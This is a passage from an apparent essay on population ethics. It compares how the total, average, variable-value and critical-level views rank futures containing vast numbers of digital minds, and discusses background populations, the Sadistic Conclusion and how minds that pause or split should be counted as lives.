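A different defence is that the total view's rivals have the same problem. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that philosophers have overlooked this because they usually compare two populations as if nobody else existed. In one of their examples, ten people live at level −10 whatever anyone does, and the choice is between adding ten people at level 9 and adding 10,000 people at level 0.000001. The average is −0.5 with the ten extra people and about −0.01 with the 10,000, so the average view ranks the 10,000 barely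 good lives higher. The totals are −10 and −99.99, so the total view ranks the ten good lives higher.

Spears and Budolfson prove that a large class of theories, including the average view, implies even the Very Repugnant Conclusion when the populations compared can include unaffected people. That theorem does not cover critical-level views, so they prove a further result using a broader definition of repugnance, which also covers tiny gains to people who already exist. They argue that an objection that applies to every theory cannot help us choose between them. That goes too far if the cases differ in how bad they are or how likely they are to arise. The total view ranks the enormous population of barely good lives higher regardless of who else exists, whereas the average view does so only with certain background populations. Still, switching to the average view does not eliminate repugnant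 conclusions.

Many specialists no longer treat the Repugnant Conclusion as decisive. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research. They do not endorse the total view, and they disagree about why the conclusion matters less than people thought. Some rely on the biases that Huemer describes and others on the impossibility theorems. Another of their reasons, that the enormous population could probably never exist, is much weaker for digital minds than for humans. They also note that Parfit, late in life, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seem implausible, though they acknowledge that he might never have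 agreed with their statement.

The statement concerns the Repugnant Conclusion, not the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to excuse. Knutsson considers the Very Repugnant Conclusion the stronger objection to the total view and complains that introductions to the subject concentrate on the weaker one.

### Whether happiness can offset another's suffering

Knutsson also rejects the common conclusion from Arrhenius's theorems that every theory is unsatisfactory in some way. Even if the proofs are valid, he argues, a theory needs to satisfy their conditions only if those conditions are reasonable. By his count, four of the six theorems assume that greater happiness for some people can make up for someone else's suffering. One such condition, General Non-Extreme Priority, implies that turning enough barely good lives into excellent ones is at least as good as slightly relieving a person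 in torment. Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to favour the first option, so he takes the theorem to show only that one of its conditions is false.

Rejecting such trades also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since no number of contented copies could then compensate for a mind at −100. Knutsson recommends a theory by the philosopher Clark Wolf, which ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Applied to the four futures, it would compare the suffering within lives rather than their overall welfare levels. If every digital mind suffered even slightly, 10^15 of them would probably contain more misery than ten billion humans, and the High future would rank below the Human-only one even though its minds live at level 100. If designers could build minds that never suffer, the digital futures would do much better, and the comparison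 might depend on whether the one point that each human gives up involves any misery.

The theory ranks an empty world above all four futures, because an empty world contains no misery. It would also rank an empty world above a world of a trillion blissful lives if just one of them included a headache. Knutsson accepts this and holds that the best possible population size is zero. Most people who find the Very Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable will find this unacceptable too. They then need a theory on which happiness can outweigh some suffering in other lives, but easily made, barely good copies cannot outweigh just any amount of it.

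## The average view and the lives already in the background

The average view appears to avoid the problem that made the total view hard to accept, because easily made copies don't improve an outcome merely by being numerous. It ranks the Human-only future above both Low and Middling, since the digital minds in those two are worse off than the humans and lower the average.

That ranking leaves out everyone who lived earlier, and including them can change what the view recommends even when all the lives are human. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, at an average level of 10. If 10 billion more live at 50, the average for all of history is about 13.6. If 100 billion more live at 45 instead, it is 27.5. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that the average view can favour a larger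 future population even when everyone in it is somewhat worse off, if future people live better than past people did.

### Adding the animals

Animals make a much bigger difference. Suppose the background population, meaning all the lives that exist whichever option people choose, includes 10^18 animals whose welfare averages 0. In the Human-only future, the humans' 5 × 10^11 points of welfare are then spread over slightly more than 10^18 lives, so the average is about 0.0000005. The table gives the averages for this background and for some smaller ones. Its last column covers the earlier gamble, in which people give up a guaranteed Human-only future for a chance of the High one, and ten billion people live neutral lives if the gamble fails.

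| Background lives at level 0 | Human-only | Low | Middling | High | Chance of High needed to justify the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 | 30 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 10^11 | 4.5 | 1 | 30 | 100 | 1 in 22 |
| 10^13 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 29.7 | 99 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10^18 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |

With 10^18 animals, the average view ranks High first, then Middling, Low and Human-only, as the total view does. It also requires about the same chance of success as the total view. The humans and digital minds are the same as before, but the humans are now only about one in every hundred million lives. Any digital mind whose level is noticeably above 0 therefore raises the average, whereas without the animals its level had to be above 50.

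The ranking changes with a background far smaller than 10^18 lives. About 6.7 billion neutral lives are enough to put Middling above Human-only, and about 490 billion put Low above it too. These thresholds would be almost the same if people built 10^52 digital minds instead of 10^15, because the thresholds depend on how much the background lives lower the average in Human-only.

### How an average turns into a critical level

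Tarsney and Thomas prove that this is an instance of a general pattern. It follows from the earlier formula for how an addition changes an average. If the background contains B lives with average welfare c, adding N lives with average welfare Q changes the overall average by

N × (Q − c) / (N + B).

The numerator of this fraction is the critical-level formula, with the background average c as the critical level. The denominator is the number of lives in the whole outcome. If B is much larger than the number of lives any option adds, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the average view ranks the options by the numerator, as a critical-level view would. With 10^18 animals, the denominators for Human-only and Low differ by 0.1%, while the numerators differ by a factor of about 2,000.

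The theorem also gives a background size that guarantees agreement between the two views. Call the options X and Y, let N_X and N_Y be the numbers of lives they add, and let V_X and V_Y be their values on the critical-level view, with V_X the larger. The average view also ranks X higher if

B > (N_X × V_Y − N_Y × V_X) / (V_X − V_Y).

Putting in the Low and Human-only futures, with c set to 0, gives the figure of 490 billion. The ten billion humans count as part of each option here, not as background, because their welfare differs between the futures. The background depends on how many lives there will be at each welfare level, not on whose lives they are, so future animals can belong to it even if our choices affect which animals are born.

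The two views also come to agree about the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. High's advantage over Human-only is about 100 times Low's on both the total view and the average view with 10^18 neutral animals in the background. With no background, Low has no advantage on the average view. This agreement about relative gaps explains why the average view permits gambles at such long odds in the table.

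The average view therefore agrees with the total view only if the background average is close to 0. If the 10^18 background lives averaged 20, the average view would rank Middling above Human-only and Low below it. If they averaged 120, even the High future would rank below Human-only, because adding a quadrillion lives at level 100 would lower the average more than adding ten billion at 50.

Tarsney and Thomas find similar convergence among theories in which equality matters. Many of these come to resemble prioritarianism, which adds up welfare but gives more weight to gains for the worse off. But large backgrounds don't make every theory more like the total view. One exception ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. With enough background lives at level 100, adding two people at 99 is better on this theory than adding one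 at 98 and another at 1,000, and adding someone at 99.9 makes the outcome worse.

### How large the real background is

About 10^11 humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas start from a low estimate of 10^11 wild mammals alive at any time and assume that only a tenth die each year, which gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. The same method gives at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over 500 million years, most of them fish. An early draft of their paper also mentions quintillions of insects and other animals alive at any one time, so if insects have welfare, even 5 × 10^20 is far too low. The 10^18 in the example is therefore cautious if fish have welfare and slightly generous if only mammals count.

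Earth's past population is still tiny beside 10^52 digital minds, so a background population larger than that would have to come from elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the universe is at least 100 times larger than the part humans could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it is beyond our influence. They call the idea of alien civilisations entirely speculative and have much less confidence in it than in their count of mammals.

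The size of the background affects how much is at stake even when it doesn't change the ranking. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion present people at level 1 and 10^17 future people at level 2, who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening. They then calculate how much welfare the present people should give up to reduce that risk by one in a billion. The average view with no background justifies a sacrifice of 0.000000002 points each. With 10^13 neutral background lives, the figure is 0.000004, and with 10^20 it is 0.02, the same as on the total view. The sacrifice grows in proportion to the number of future people only with the largest of these backgrounds. An averagist who accepts a moderate background therefore cares a great deal about the future but not much about how many people it contains.

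### Ignoring the past and discounting animals

An averagist could reply that we should base decisions only on the lives we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up on making the world as a whole better, which was much of the appeal of ranking whole outcomes. They also show that this approach can lead people with identical values to work against each other.

In their example, the first agent, here called Ann, must create either one person at level 0, whose life will be over before Ben chooses, or one person at level −1, who will live afterwards. Ben must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that finished life and creates the one person at 6, since 6 is a higher average than 5. From Ann's earlier standpoint, the average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that life, and he does better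 by creating three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. Ann therefore creates the miserable person. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

Excluding the past might not shrink the background enough. Most of our choices hardly affect how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10^12 wild mammals will live in that time. If their average welfare is 0, 10^12 is twice the number needed to rank Low above Human-only. But a civilisation that builds a quadrillion digital minds might transform the habitats of wild animals, and fewer of those animals would then belong to the background.

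Another way to shrink the background is to give simple animals less weight. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested counting a mouse as a fiftieth of a person, which would reduce the weighted count of mammals to about 10^16. Weighting them by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10^13. As the table shows, a background of 10^13 still produces the total view's ranking, though with lower stakes. Anyone who discounts mice for their simplicity should presumably also discount simple digital minds, which would weaken the case for building them.

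If we ignore animals, about 10^11 past humans remain. If they averaged 0, the average view would rank Low last but Middling above Human-only, so it would reject only one of the two futures it seemed to reject at the start. Past humans probably did better than 0, but Middling still ranks above Human-only as long as they averaged less than about 28. To restore the original ranking, an averagist has to exclude animals and either exclude past people or claim that most of them lived rather well.

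### Repugnant Addition and miserable additions

People often adopt the average view to escape the Repugnant Conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas show that the view implies a similar conclusion, which they call Repugnant Addition. For any population of excellent lives and any lower but positive level of welfare, there is some background population for which adding enough lives at the lower level is better than adding the excellent ones. If the background contains 10^18 animals with neutral lives, for example, adding 600 billion digital minds at level 1 raises the average more than adding ten billion people at level 50.

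A long history of animals with roughly neutral lives is enough for the average view's dependence on who else exists to matter. This dependence would be less worrying if the background population had to be unusual.

If the background average is above zero, the average view runs into the Sadistic Conclusion instead: it sometimes prefers adding miserable lives to adding good ones. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, start with ten people at level 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so the average view prefers adding the miserable life. The same thing happens at any scale. With 10^18 background lives at level 10, adding ten billion minds at −100 lowers the average less than adding ten trillion at level 9. The total view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, and critical-level views with a positive critical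 level avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view gives both kinds of unwelcome answer, each with a different background, and Tarsney and Thomas count this against it.

The average view gives its harshest results when the background average is below zero. Suppose that the 10^18 animals average −10 and that people build 10^15 digital minds at −5. Each of these minds has a life worse than no life at all, and together they subtract 5 × 10^15 from total welfare. But they raise the average from about −10 to about −9.995, so the average view counts adding them as an improvement. It even ranks adding them above adding 10^13 minds at level 100, which would raise the average by only about 0.001.

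Tarsney and Thomas consider it plausible that average welfare in the background population is negative. Most wild animals die very young, which suggests an average close to zero, and if welfare consists of pleasure and pain, their suffering could push it below zero. If advanced civilisations elsewhere make up most of the background population, the average could be almost anything.

*The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) defends averaging but concedes that it fails here. Grill holds that lives with negative welfare always make things worse in themselves, so averaging should apply only to future lives with positive welfare. This avoids the result about miserable minds, but averagists then need another theory for bad lives and a way to combine the two, which Grill acknowledges still have to be worked out.

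### Variable-value views

The philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed theories that lie between the total and average views. Their motivation, Greaves explains, is that adding a happy person seems more worthwhile if only ten other people will ever live than if 100 billion will. On these variable-value views, the value of an outcome is Q × g(N), where Q is average welfare, N is the number of lives, and g is a function that rises with N, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. The formula approximates the total view while N is small, because g is then close to a straight line, and the average view once g is near its ceiling, because extra lives then hardly change it.

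The ceiling blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. If g can never exceed 10^13, no population at level 1 can be worth more than 10^13, however large it is. A big enough population at level 50 will be worth more than that.

If we leave out the background lives, every variable-value view ranks the High future first, because it has the highest average and no future has more lives. Middling ranks above Low because it has a higher average and the same number of lives. The position of the Human-only future depends on how quickly g levels off. One simple choice is g(N) = N × K / (N + K), where K is the ceiling. The value of an outcome is then K times the average it would have if K neutral lives were added. The rows of the earlier table therefore also show what happens as K grows. With K at 10^9, which is below the first threshold, Human-only comes second, as on the average view. With K at 10^11 it comes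 third, and with K at 10^13 it comes last, as on the total view. Hurka and Ng's idea doesn't determine K, so someone who holds a variable-value view could accept or reject the Low and Middling futures.

A real background population removes most of this freedom. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, variable-value views, like the average view, converge to a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. How large the background must be depends on g, which can stay nearly linear up to any population size. In the example with 10^18 neutral animals, the choice of g doesn't affect the ranking, because the total and average views rank the four futures identically, and whenever both rank one outcome above another, every view of the form Q × g(N) does too.

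Greaves notes that these views also share the average view's faults. In large populations, they can imply that adding a good life makes things worse, and that adding miserable lives is better than adding good ones. The philosopher Ted Sider constructed a theory that gives each further life less weight without ever implying that adding a good life is bad, but it does this by giving the most weight to the best-off person. If one person has a welfare level of 100 and another has 20, the theory implies that moving both to 60 makes the outcome worse. Sider offered it only to show that such a theory is possible.

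### Whether distant lives should matter

Many philosophers think that lives unaffected by a choice should not alter the ranking of the options, a principle called separability. The total and critical-level views satisfy it, but the average and variable-value views violate it. Jeff McMahan objected to such violations in 1981, and Parfit gave the objection its best-known form when he argued that research on how well the ancient Egyptians lived can't be relevant to whether to have a child today.

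With a large background, facts about Egyptians would almost never affect a decision. If 100 million of them turned out to have had a welfare of 40 instead of 20, an average over 10^18 lives would rise by only 0.000000002. Facts about animals would matter far more. If the 10^18 animals averaged 0, the average view would rank the Low future above the Human-only one, and if they averaged 2, it would rank them the other way round. Whether to build a quadrillion barely happy minds would then depend on whether extinct fish had slightly better lives than we thought. That seems no more relevant to the decision than Egyptology, and nobody knows how to find out how good those lives were.

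Grill responds by averaging within periods and then adding up the averages. Each life counts towards the year in which it begins, so the Egyptians affect only the averages for their own time. But this also gives up the original verdict on the Low future. Suppose everyone in the Human-only future belongs to one generation, while the digital minds in the Low future arrive in a thousand successive generations of a trillion each. The sum of averages is 50 for Human-only and about 1,000 for Low. Grill accepts that a long enough series of barely good generations can be better than a short series of excellent ones, and argues that this is less troubling than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion because the survival of a population seems to matter more than its size.

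Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply that sharing a birth year doesn't make two lives relevant to each other. On Grill's view, a woman in ancient Mesoamerica would have had to consider the Egyptians of her time, whom she could never have heard of. Parents today might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, because a happy child would raise the average of a smaller group by more. Observers moving at different speeds also disagree about which lives in distant galaxies begin at the same time, so there is no single fact about it.

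They also show that adding up the averages for each period can reward making everybody worse off. Suppose two people at levels 21 and 31 are born in the first period and one person at 11 in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period, and all three people lose one point, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. An operator could keep a digital mind in storage and start it later, whereas one could doubt that a human born decades later would be the same person. The operator could therefore raise the score by rescheduling minds, even if every mind ended up worse off.

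Grill defends the average view on more philosophical grounds, arguing that the value of future lives is collective. It matters that future generations live well, but one more unremarkable life adds nothing. Suppose someone sets up a trust fund that will benefit a person born in 2207, then learns that twice as many people as expected will be born that year. Grill finds it plausible that the benefit is now worth half as much. He doesn't extend this to people who already exist, whose welfare he thinks matters in itself. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears answer that a set of people born in the same year has no interests of its own to weigh against those of its members. The average view also doesn't match the claim that one more unremarkable life adds nothing, because it gives an extra life no value only when that life is exactly average.

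One can reject the influence of Egyptians and fish without accepting full separability. Tarsney and colleagues allow that other people's welfare might be relevant when they share a community or an economy with the new person. A digital mind that would work alongside much richer humans could be a worse addition than the same mind living among equals. An averagist might therefore try to average within communities. But a person can have ties to a neighbour who has ties to a stranger, without having any to the stranger. There may therefore be no way to divide everyone into separate groups in which all the members matter to one another and no outsider matters to them.

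Sensitivity to the background also lets other people manipulate averagists. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that averagists live in the Milky Way and supporters of the total view live in the Andromeda galaxy. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of tiny creatures with nearly neutral lives and send proof to the averagists, who would then have to act almost exactly as the total view recommends. Tarsney and Thomas don't treat this as a strong objection, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way. But a company could do the same with digital minds. If it wanted averagists to approve the Low future, it could first run 500 billion neutral minds. The averagists would regret those minds, but they would then have to rank Low above Human-only.

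## Critical-level views and how experience is divided into lives

On a critical-level view, those 500 billion neutral minds would not help the company. With a critical level of 10, they subtract the same amount from every option's score, so the gaps between the options don't change. Extinct fish and ancient Egyptians don't affect any comparison for the same reason. But applying the view requires deciding where the critical level lies and where one life ends and another begins, and both are hard to decide for digital minds.

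### Where a critical level comes from

Critical-level views come from economics. *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (Blackorby and Donaldson 1984) derived them from axioms, conditions that an acceptable ranking should meet. The most important is a strong form of separability. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) illustrates it with a group who leave Earth, lose contact with it and settle on a distant planet. When the settlers compare their options, it seems irrelevant how many people live on Earth or how well they live. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) derived the same family of views from a narrower axiom, which sets aside only the welfare of the dead.

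The axiom leads to a single fixed critical level. Suppose that adding a life at level 10 to some population leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. If the rest of the population is irrelevant, adding a life at 10 must also leave the outcome exactly as good for every other population, whatever its size. Blackorby and colleagues report a proof that, given a few standard conditions such as impartiality, only critical-level views satisfy the axiom. These views include the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and versions that give priority to the worse off.

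The choice of critical level can matter even within one family. In another of their examples, a parent with wellbeing 6 can spend money on a disabled child, who will then live at 5, or leave that child at 0 and have a second child who will live at 6. The totals are 11 and 12, so the total view ranks having the second child higher. Any critical level above 1 reverses this ranking. With a critical level of 2, for example, the scores are 7 and 6.

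The philosopher John Broome started from the intuition of neutrality, his term for the view that adding a person to the world is "very often ethically neutral". A single critical level fits this intuition poorly because it makes only one exact level of welfare neutral. According to Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's *The structure of critical sets* (2025), Broome also objected in 1992 that such a level would be hard to identify and justify.

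### How much depends on the level

A positive critical level blocks the Repugnant Conclusion because lives below the level only lower the score, however many there are. The table shows how three of the four futures score as the level changes.

| Critical level | Human-only | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^16 |
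| 1.1 | 4.9 × 10^11 | −1.0 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^16 |
| 10 | 4.0 × 10^11 | −9.0 × 10^15 | 9.0 × 10^16 |
| 99 | −4.9 × 10^11 | −9.8 × 10^16 | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| 101 | −5.1 × 10^11 | −1.0 × 10^17 | −1.0 × 10^15 |

As the critical level rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the Low future goes from about 200 times as good as the Human-only future to very bad, although nobody's life has changed. The High future switches in the same way between 99 and 101. With 10^15 minds, raising the level by 0.01 lowers a future's score by 10^13, which is 20 times the value of the whole Human-only future on the total view. Nobody knows how to fix a critical level that precisely. Dividing one's confidence among several levels doesn't remove the difficulty, since Greaves and Ord find that for large populations this amounts to ranking by some critical-level view.

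Raising the critical level above 100 is an uncomfortable way to reject the High future, because it also makes every life in the Human-only future count as a loss, since those people live at 50. The Human-only future would still rank above the High one, but an empty world, which scores 0, would rank above both.

Lives close to the critical level cause problems wherever the level is set. At a level of 10, slightly more than 40 trillion minds at 10.01 would outrank the ten billion people of the Human-only future, which Sakamoto discusses as the weak repugnant conclusion. This may be acceptable if a life at 10 is already decent, but then it is harder to accept that a single mind at 10 is better than a quadrillion minds at 9.99. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* describes long lives full of great joys and terrible lows, in which one extra hangnail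 moves a life from above the level to below it. One life without the hangnail is then better than any number of lives with it. If a company ran a quadrillion copies of one such mind, a change that small would determine whether the whole project was good or bad.

Another option is to give digital minds a separate critical level, much as Cato and Ishida (2022) consider critical levels for populations of several species in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*. But if the level were 0 for digital minds and 10 for humans, the Low future would again rank far above the Human-only one. Keeping the level at 10 for both avoids this ranking but has a different problem.

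### The Sadistic Conclusion at digital scale

With a critical level of 10, adding 10^15 minds at welfare 1, as in the Low future, changes the score by 10^15 × (1 − 10), or −9 × 10^15. Adding 10^13 minds at welfare −100 changes it by 10^13 × (−100 − 10), or −1.1 × 10^15. The view therefore ranks creating ten trillion miserable minds above creating a quadrillion minds whose lives are worth living. The total view ranks them the other way round, because it scores adding the miserable minds at −10^15 and adding the others at +10^15.

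This is the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level views with a positive level imply it regardless of who else exists, whereas the average view implies it only for some existing populations. *Population Ethics* points out that the problem gets worse as the level rises. At a level of 10, even 80 trillion minds at −100 are less bad than the quadrillion at 1. At a level of 50, even 320 trillion minds at −100 are less bad.

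Blackorby and colleagues accept the conclusion and give two reasons. The first breaks the comparison into steps. If all ten trillion miserable minds rise from −100 to 1, the outcome improves greatly. If more minds are then added at level 1, each lowers the score by 9, and after about 112 trillion additions the outcome is worse than the original one. Anyone who thinks each addition is bad should expect enough of them to outweigh the improvement. The argument is valid, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that creating a mind with a life worth living is bad.

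Their other reason is that the conclusion compares two bad options. If some available option has average welfare above the critical level, it ranks above both. Someone who can choose the Human-only future would therefore create neither group of minds. But people often have to choose which risk to reduce. Suppose one policy lowers the chance of creating the quadrillion minds at level 1 by one percentage point, and another does the same for the ten trillion minds at −100. On the critical-level view, the first policy, which makes the barely good lives less likely, is about eight times as valuable.

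### Rules that avoid both conclusions

Some rules avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. One, from Blackorby and colleagues, uses the critical-level formula when average welfare is above the critical level, the average view when the average is between zero and that level, and the total view when it is zero or below. Any outcome in a higher band ranks above any outcome in a lower one. Compared on their own, the quadrillion minds at level 1 therefore rank above the ten trillion at −100.

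The view gives up separability, because the band depends on the welfare of everyone who ever lives. In the example of the parent, with a level of 2, having one child is better if the ancient mathematician Euclid had a welfare level of 10, but having two is better if his was −14. Blackorby and colleagues would rather keep separability and accept the Sadistic Conclusion.

One of Sakamoto's rules adds two numbers. The first rises with total welfare but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product of all n welfare levels), or zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. The ceiling limits how much value barely good lives can add by being numerous, while excellent lives have a high geometric mean. Adding miserable lives never beats adding good ones, because it lowers the total and sets the second number to zero.

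Under this rule, one neutral life can sharply lower a good future's score. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the first number is never negative when total welfare is positive. The Human-only future then scores between 50 and 51, and the High future scores about 100. If one of the quadrillion digital minds in the High future has a neutral life, that future scores less than 1. Sakamoto acknowledges that a single such life could ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people, and that no improvement to the other lives could make up for it.

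History has surely contained a life with welfare at or below zero. If so, the second number is zero for every option, and the rule ranks options by total welfare, possibly with extra weight for the worse off. The Low future would rank above the Human-only one after all.

Another of Sakamoto's rules compares bad lives first and uses good lives only to break ties, so one slightly bad life outweighs any amount of happiness. Sakamoto considers neither rule acceptable, and proves that slightly stronger versions of the two requirements conflict with standard conditions such as continuity.

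### Critical ranges and comparisons with no answer

Blackorby and Donaldson replied to Broome's criticism in 1992 by replacing the single critical level with a range. On these critical-range views, one outcome is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range, apart from a technicality about the endpoints. If the ranking depends on which level is used, neither outcome is better, and they aren't equally good either. According to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Broome takes this to mean that it is indeterminate which is better, while some other philosophers say the two are on a par.

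With a range from 0 to 10, the High and Middling futures are both better than the Human-only one, because they score higher at every level in the range. The Low future scores higher than the Human-only one at a level of 0 but lower at a level of 10, so neither is ranked above the other. The quadrillion minds at 1 and the ten trillion at −100 are also unranked, because the good lives score higher if the critical level is below about 2 and the miserable ones score higher if it is above that. The view no longer implies that the miserable lives are less bad, but it doesn't imply that the good lives are better either.

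A critical-range view can fail to rank two futures even when one seems clearly worse. Suppose that building 10^15 minds at level 5 would lower all ten billion humans from 50 to −50, a total loss of 10^12 points. The new minds add 5 × 10^15 points if the critical level is 0 and subtract the same amount if it is 10. The view therefore can't rank this outcome below the Human-only future, even though it combines a catastrophe for humans with supposedly neutral additions. Broome worried that neutral lives could "swallow up" losses in this way. Some defenders of critical ranges accept the result.

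*Population Ethics* describes a version, along lines suggested by Johan Gustafsson, in which lives within the range are neither good nor bad for those who live them. This removes the sadistic comparison, because the lives of the minds at level 1 would no longer count as good. It still leaves the Low and Human-only futures unranked, so it won't satisfy anyone who is sure that the Human-only future is better.

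### A life that may or may not have resumed

Critical-level views subtract the critical level once for each life, not once for each year or moment. Blackorby and colleagues evaluate whole lives because applying a population principle to one period at a time can imply that we should kill people whose lives are worth living. Applying critical-level views therefore requires a way to tell whether two stretches of experience belong to the same life.

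Thornley argues in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that this causes serious problems. In one of his cases, a future scientist called Mina has Tutankhamun's DNA and information about his memories and desires. She can create either a duplicate of him, who will live at level 9, or a new person called Bukayo, who will live at level 10. Tutankhamun's life in ancient Egypt was at level 10, and the critical level is 4. The scores below include that ancient life.

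| Mina's choice | Total view | Critical-level view, if Tutankhamun's life resumes | Critical-level view, if a new life begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the duplicate | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| Create Bukayo | 20 | 12 | 12 |

On the total view, creating Bukayo is better in either case. On the critical-level view, the answer depends on whether the duplicate continues Tutankhamun's life, because the formula subtracts the critical level only once from a life that resumes. If similarity of memory and character settles this, Mina might have to research the pharaoh's memories and character to know whether creating Bukayo is better. Supporters of critical-level views often say that one of the main advantages of these views is that such choices don't depend on facts about ancient Egyptians. Thornley also has some sympathy for a quicker argument that there may be no fact about whether the life has resumed,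 and that if there isn't, the value of the outcome can't depend on it.

Defenders can keep Egyptology irrelevant by treating a life like a fire. A new fire lit where an old one went out is a different fire, however similar the two look. On this account, the duplicate definitely has a new life, but any interruption, however short, ends a life for good.

### Software that pauses, restarts or splits

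An operator can pause a program, save its state, and restart it later on another machine. Such interruptions are ordinary for software but science fiction for humans. Suppose that an operator pauses a digital mind nine times, and that its ten stretches of experience are worth 10 each. If one life continues through the pauses, it is worth 100, and a critical-level view with a critical level of 10 scores it at 90. If each pause ends a life, there are ten lives worth 10 each, and their total score is 0. The total view gives 100 in both cases.

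Dividing each digital mind's experience into more lives could reverse the ranking of the High future. If each mind counts as ten lives at 10, the digital minds contribute nothing to the score. The humans contribute 3.9 × 10^11, so the High future falls just below the Human-only one, which scores 4 × 10^11. If each mind counts as twenty lives at 5, the digital minds contribute −10^17.

Counting lives differently can also make a future look better. Suppose the minds in the Low future run one after another in groups of twenty, and each passes on enough memory for the whole group to count as one life at 20. Each group then adds 10, whereas twenty separate lives would subtract 180. A company could turn the Low future from very bad to very good by transferring memory files, even if no moment of anyone's experience improved.

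Treating lives like fires gives extreme results here. A computer that shares its processor among several programs can run each in short bursts, and a mind run this way need not notice the gaps. If a life worth 100 consists of a million bursts, and each burst counts as a separate life, the total is about −10 million, roughly as bad as 91,000 minds at −100. Thornley calls the general result the Blinking Sadistic Conclusion.

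If similarity of memory and character determines where lives end, pauses don't end a life, but gradual changes become a problem. Thornley imagines a machine that replaces a man's cells with those of someone new, with settings from 0, which leaves him unchanged, to 1,000, which produces a different person. If two stretches of experience either belong to the same life or don't, there must be a setting at which replacing a few more cells starts a new life and lowers the score by the full critical level. Engineers who update a digital mind in small steps would have to ask at each step whether they had started a new life. The score could instead fall gradually as the resemblance weakens, but then the value of creating Tutankhamun's duplicate would again depend on how closely he resembles the pharaoh.

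Critical-level views have even more trouble with minds that split. Suppose one running mind splits into 10^15 branches, each with further experience worth 1. If every branch counts as a new life, the branches subtract 9 × 10^15, even though each remembers the original mind's past and continues from it without a break. Subtracting only half the critical level from each branch would still make the split bad. If the formula subtracts nothing, the branches add 10^15, and a future much like the Low one again ranks far above the Human-only future. Thornley calls this the Splitting Repugnant Conclusion. A company could then avoid the penalty for creating barely good minds by splitting one mind instead of starting each mind separately. Whether identical branches add value at all is a separate question.

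### How a defender could reply

A defender could plausibly argue that the division into lives matters because one continuing mind can finish projects and keep friendships, while ten short-lived minds can't. But those benefits should already make the single life better than the sum of its parts, and the total view would count them too. The critical-level view adds a further difference of 90 points even when both cases contain only mild, uniform pleasure and nobody has any projects. Thornley thinks resemblance to an earlier life shouldn't matter in such a case. A defender could answer that continuing someone's life is better than creating a stranger, even if the experiences are the same.

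Another reply is to deny that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its parts. The way experience is divided into lives would then make no difference only if joining two stretches of experience reduced their combined welfare by exactly the critical level. With a critical level of 10, ten stretches worth 10 each would make a life with a welfare of 10, which scores 0, the same as ten separate lives. But this would mean that anyone whose next moment is worth less than 10 on its own would be better off dying now.

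Defenders could lower the critical level instead. Counting one life as ten reduces the total value by 90 points at a critical level of 10 and by only 9 points at a level of 1. However, a lower level also brings the view closer to the total view and gives less protection against the Repugnant Conclusion.

Defenders could also adopt a rule based on memory and character and accept some arbitrary borderline cases. Such a rule is easier to apply to software, because an operator who keeps saved states can compare them directly, whereas Mina has to reconstruct a pharaoh's tastes. But even good records wouldn't show how similar two stretches of experience must be to belong to one life. With 10^15 minds, the choice of threshold could determine whether the High future is better than the Human-only one.

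Average views face the same difficulty. If no one else exists, experience worth 100 in total gives an average of 100 when counted as one life, but 10 when counted as ten equal lives. Thornley says that a companion paper raises similar problems about personal identity for person-affecting views. He concludes that people should shift some of their confidence towards the total view. Someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion intolerable could accept this argument and still think that uncertainty about how to count lives is the smaller problem.

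## Person-affecting views and minds that do not yet exist

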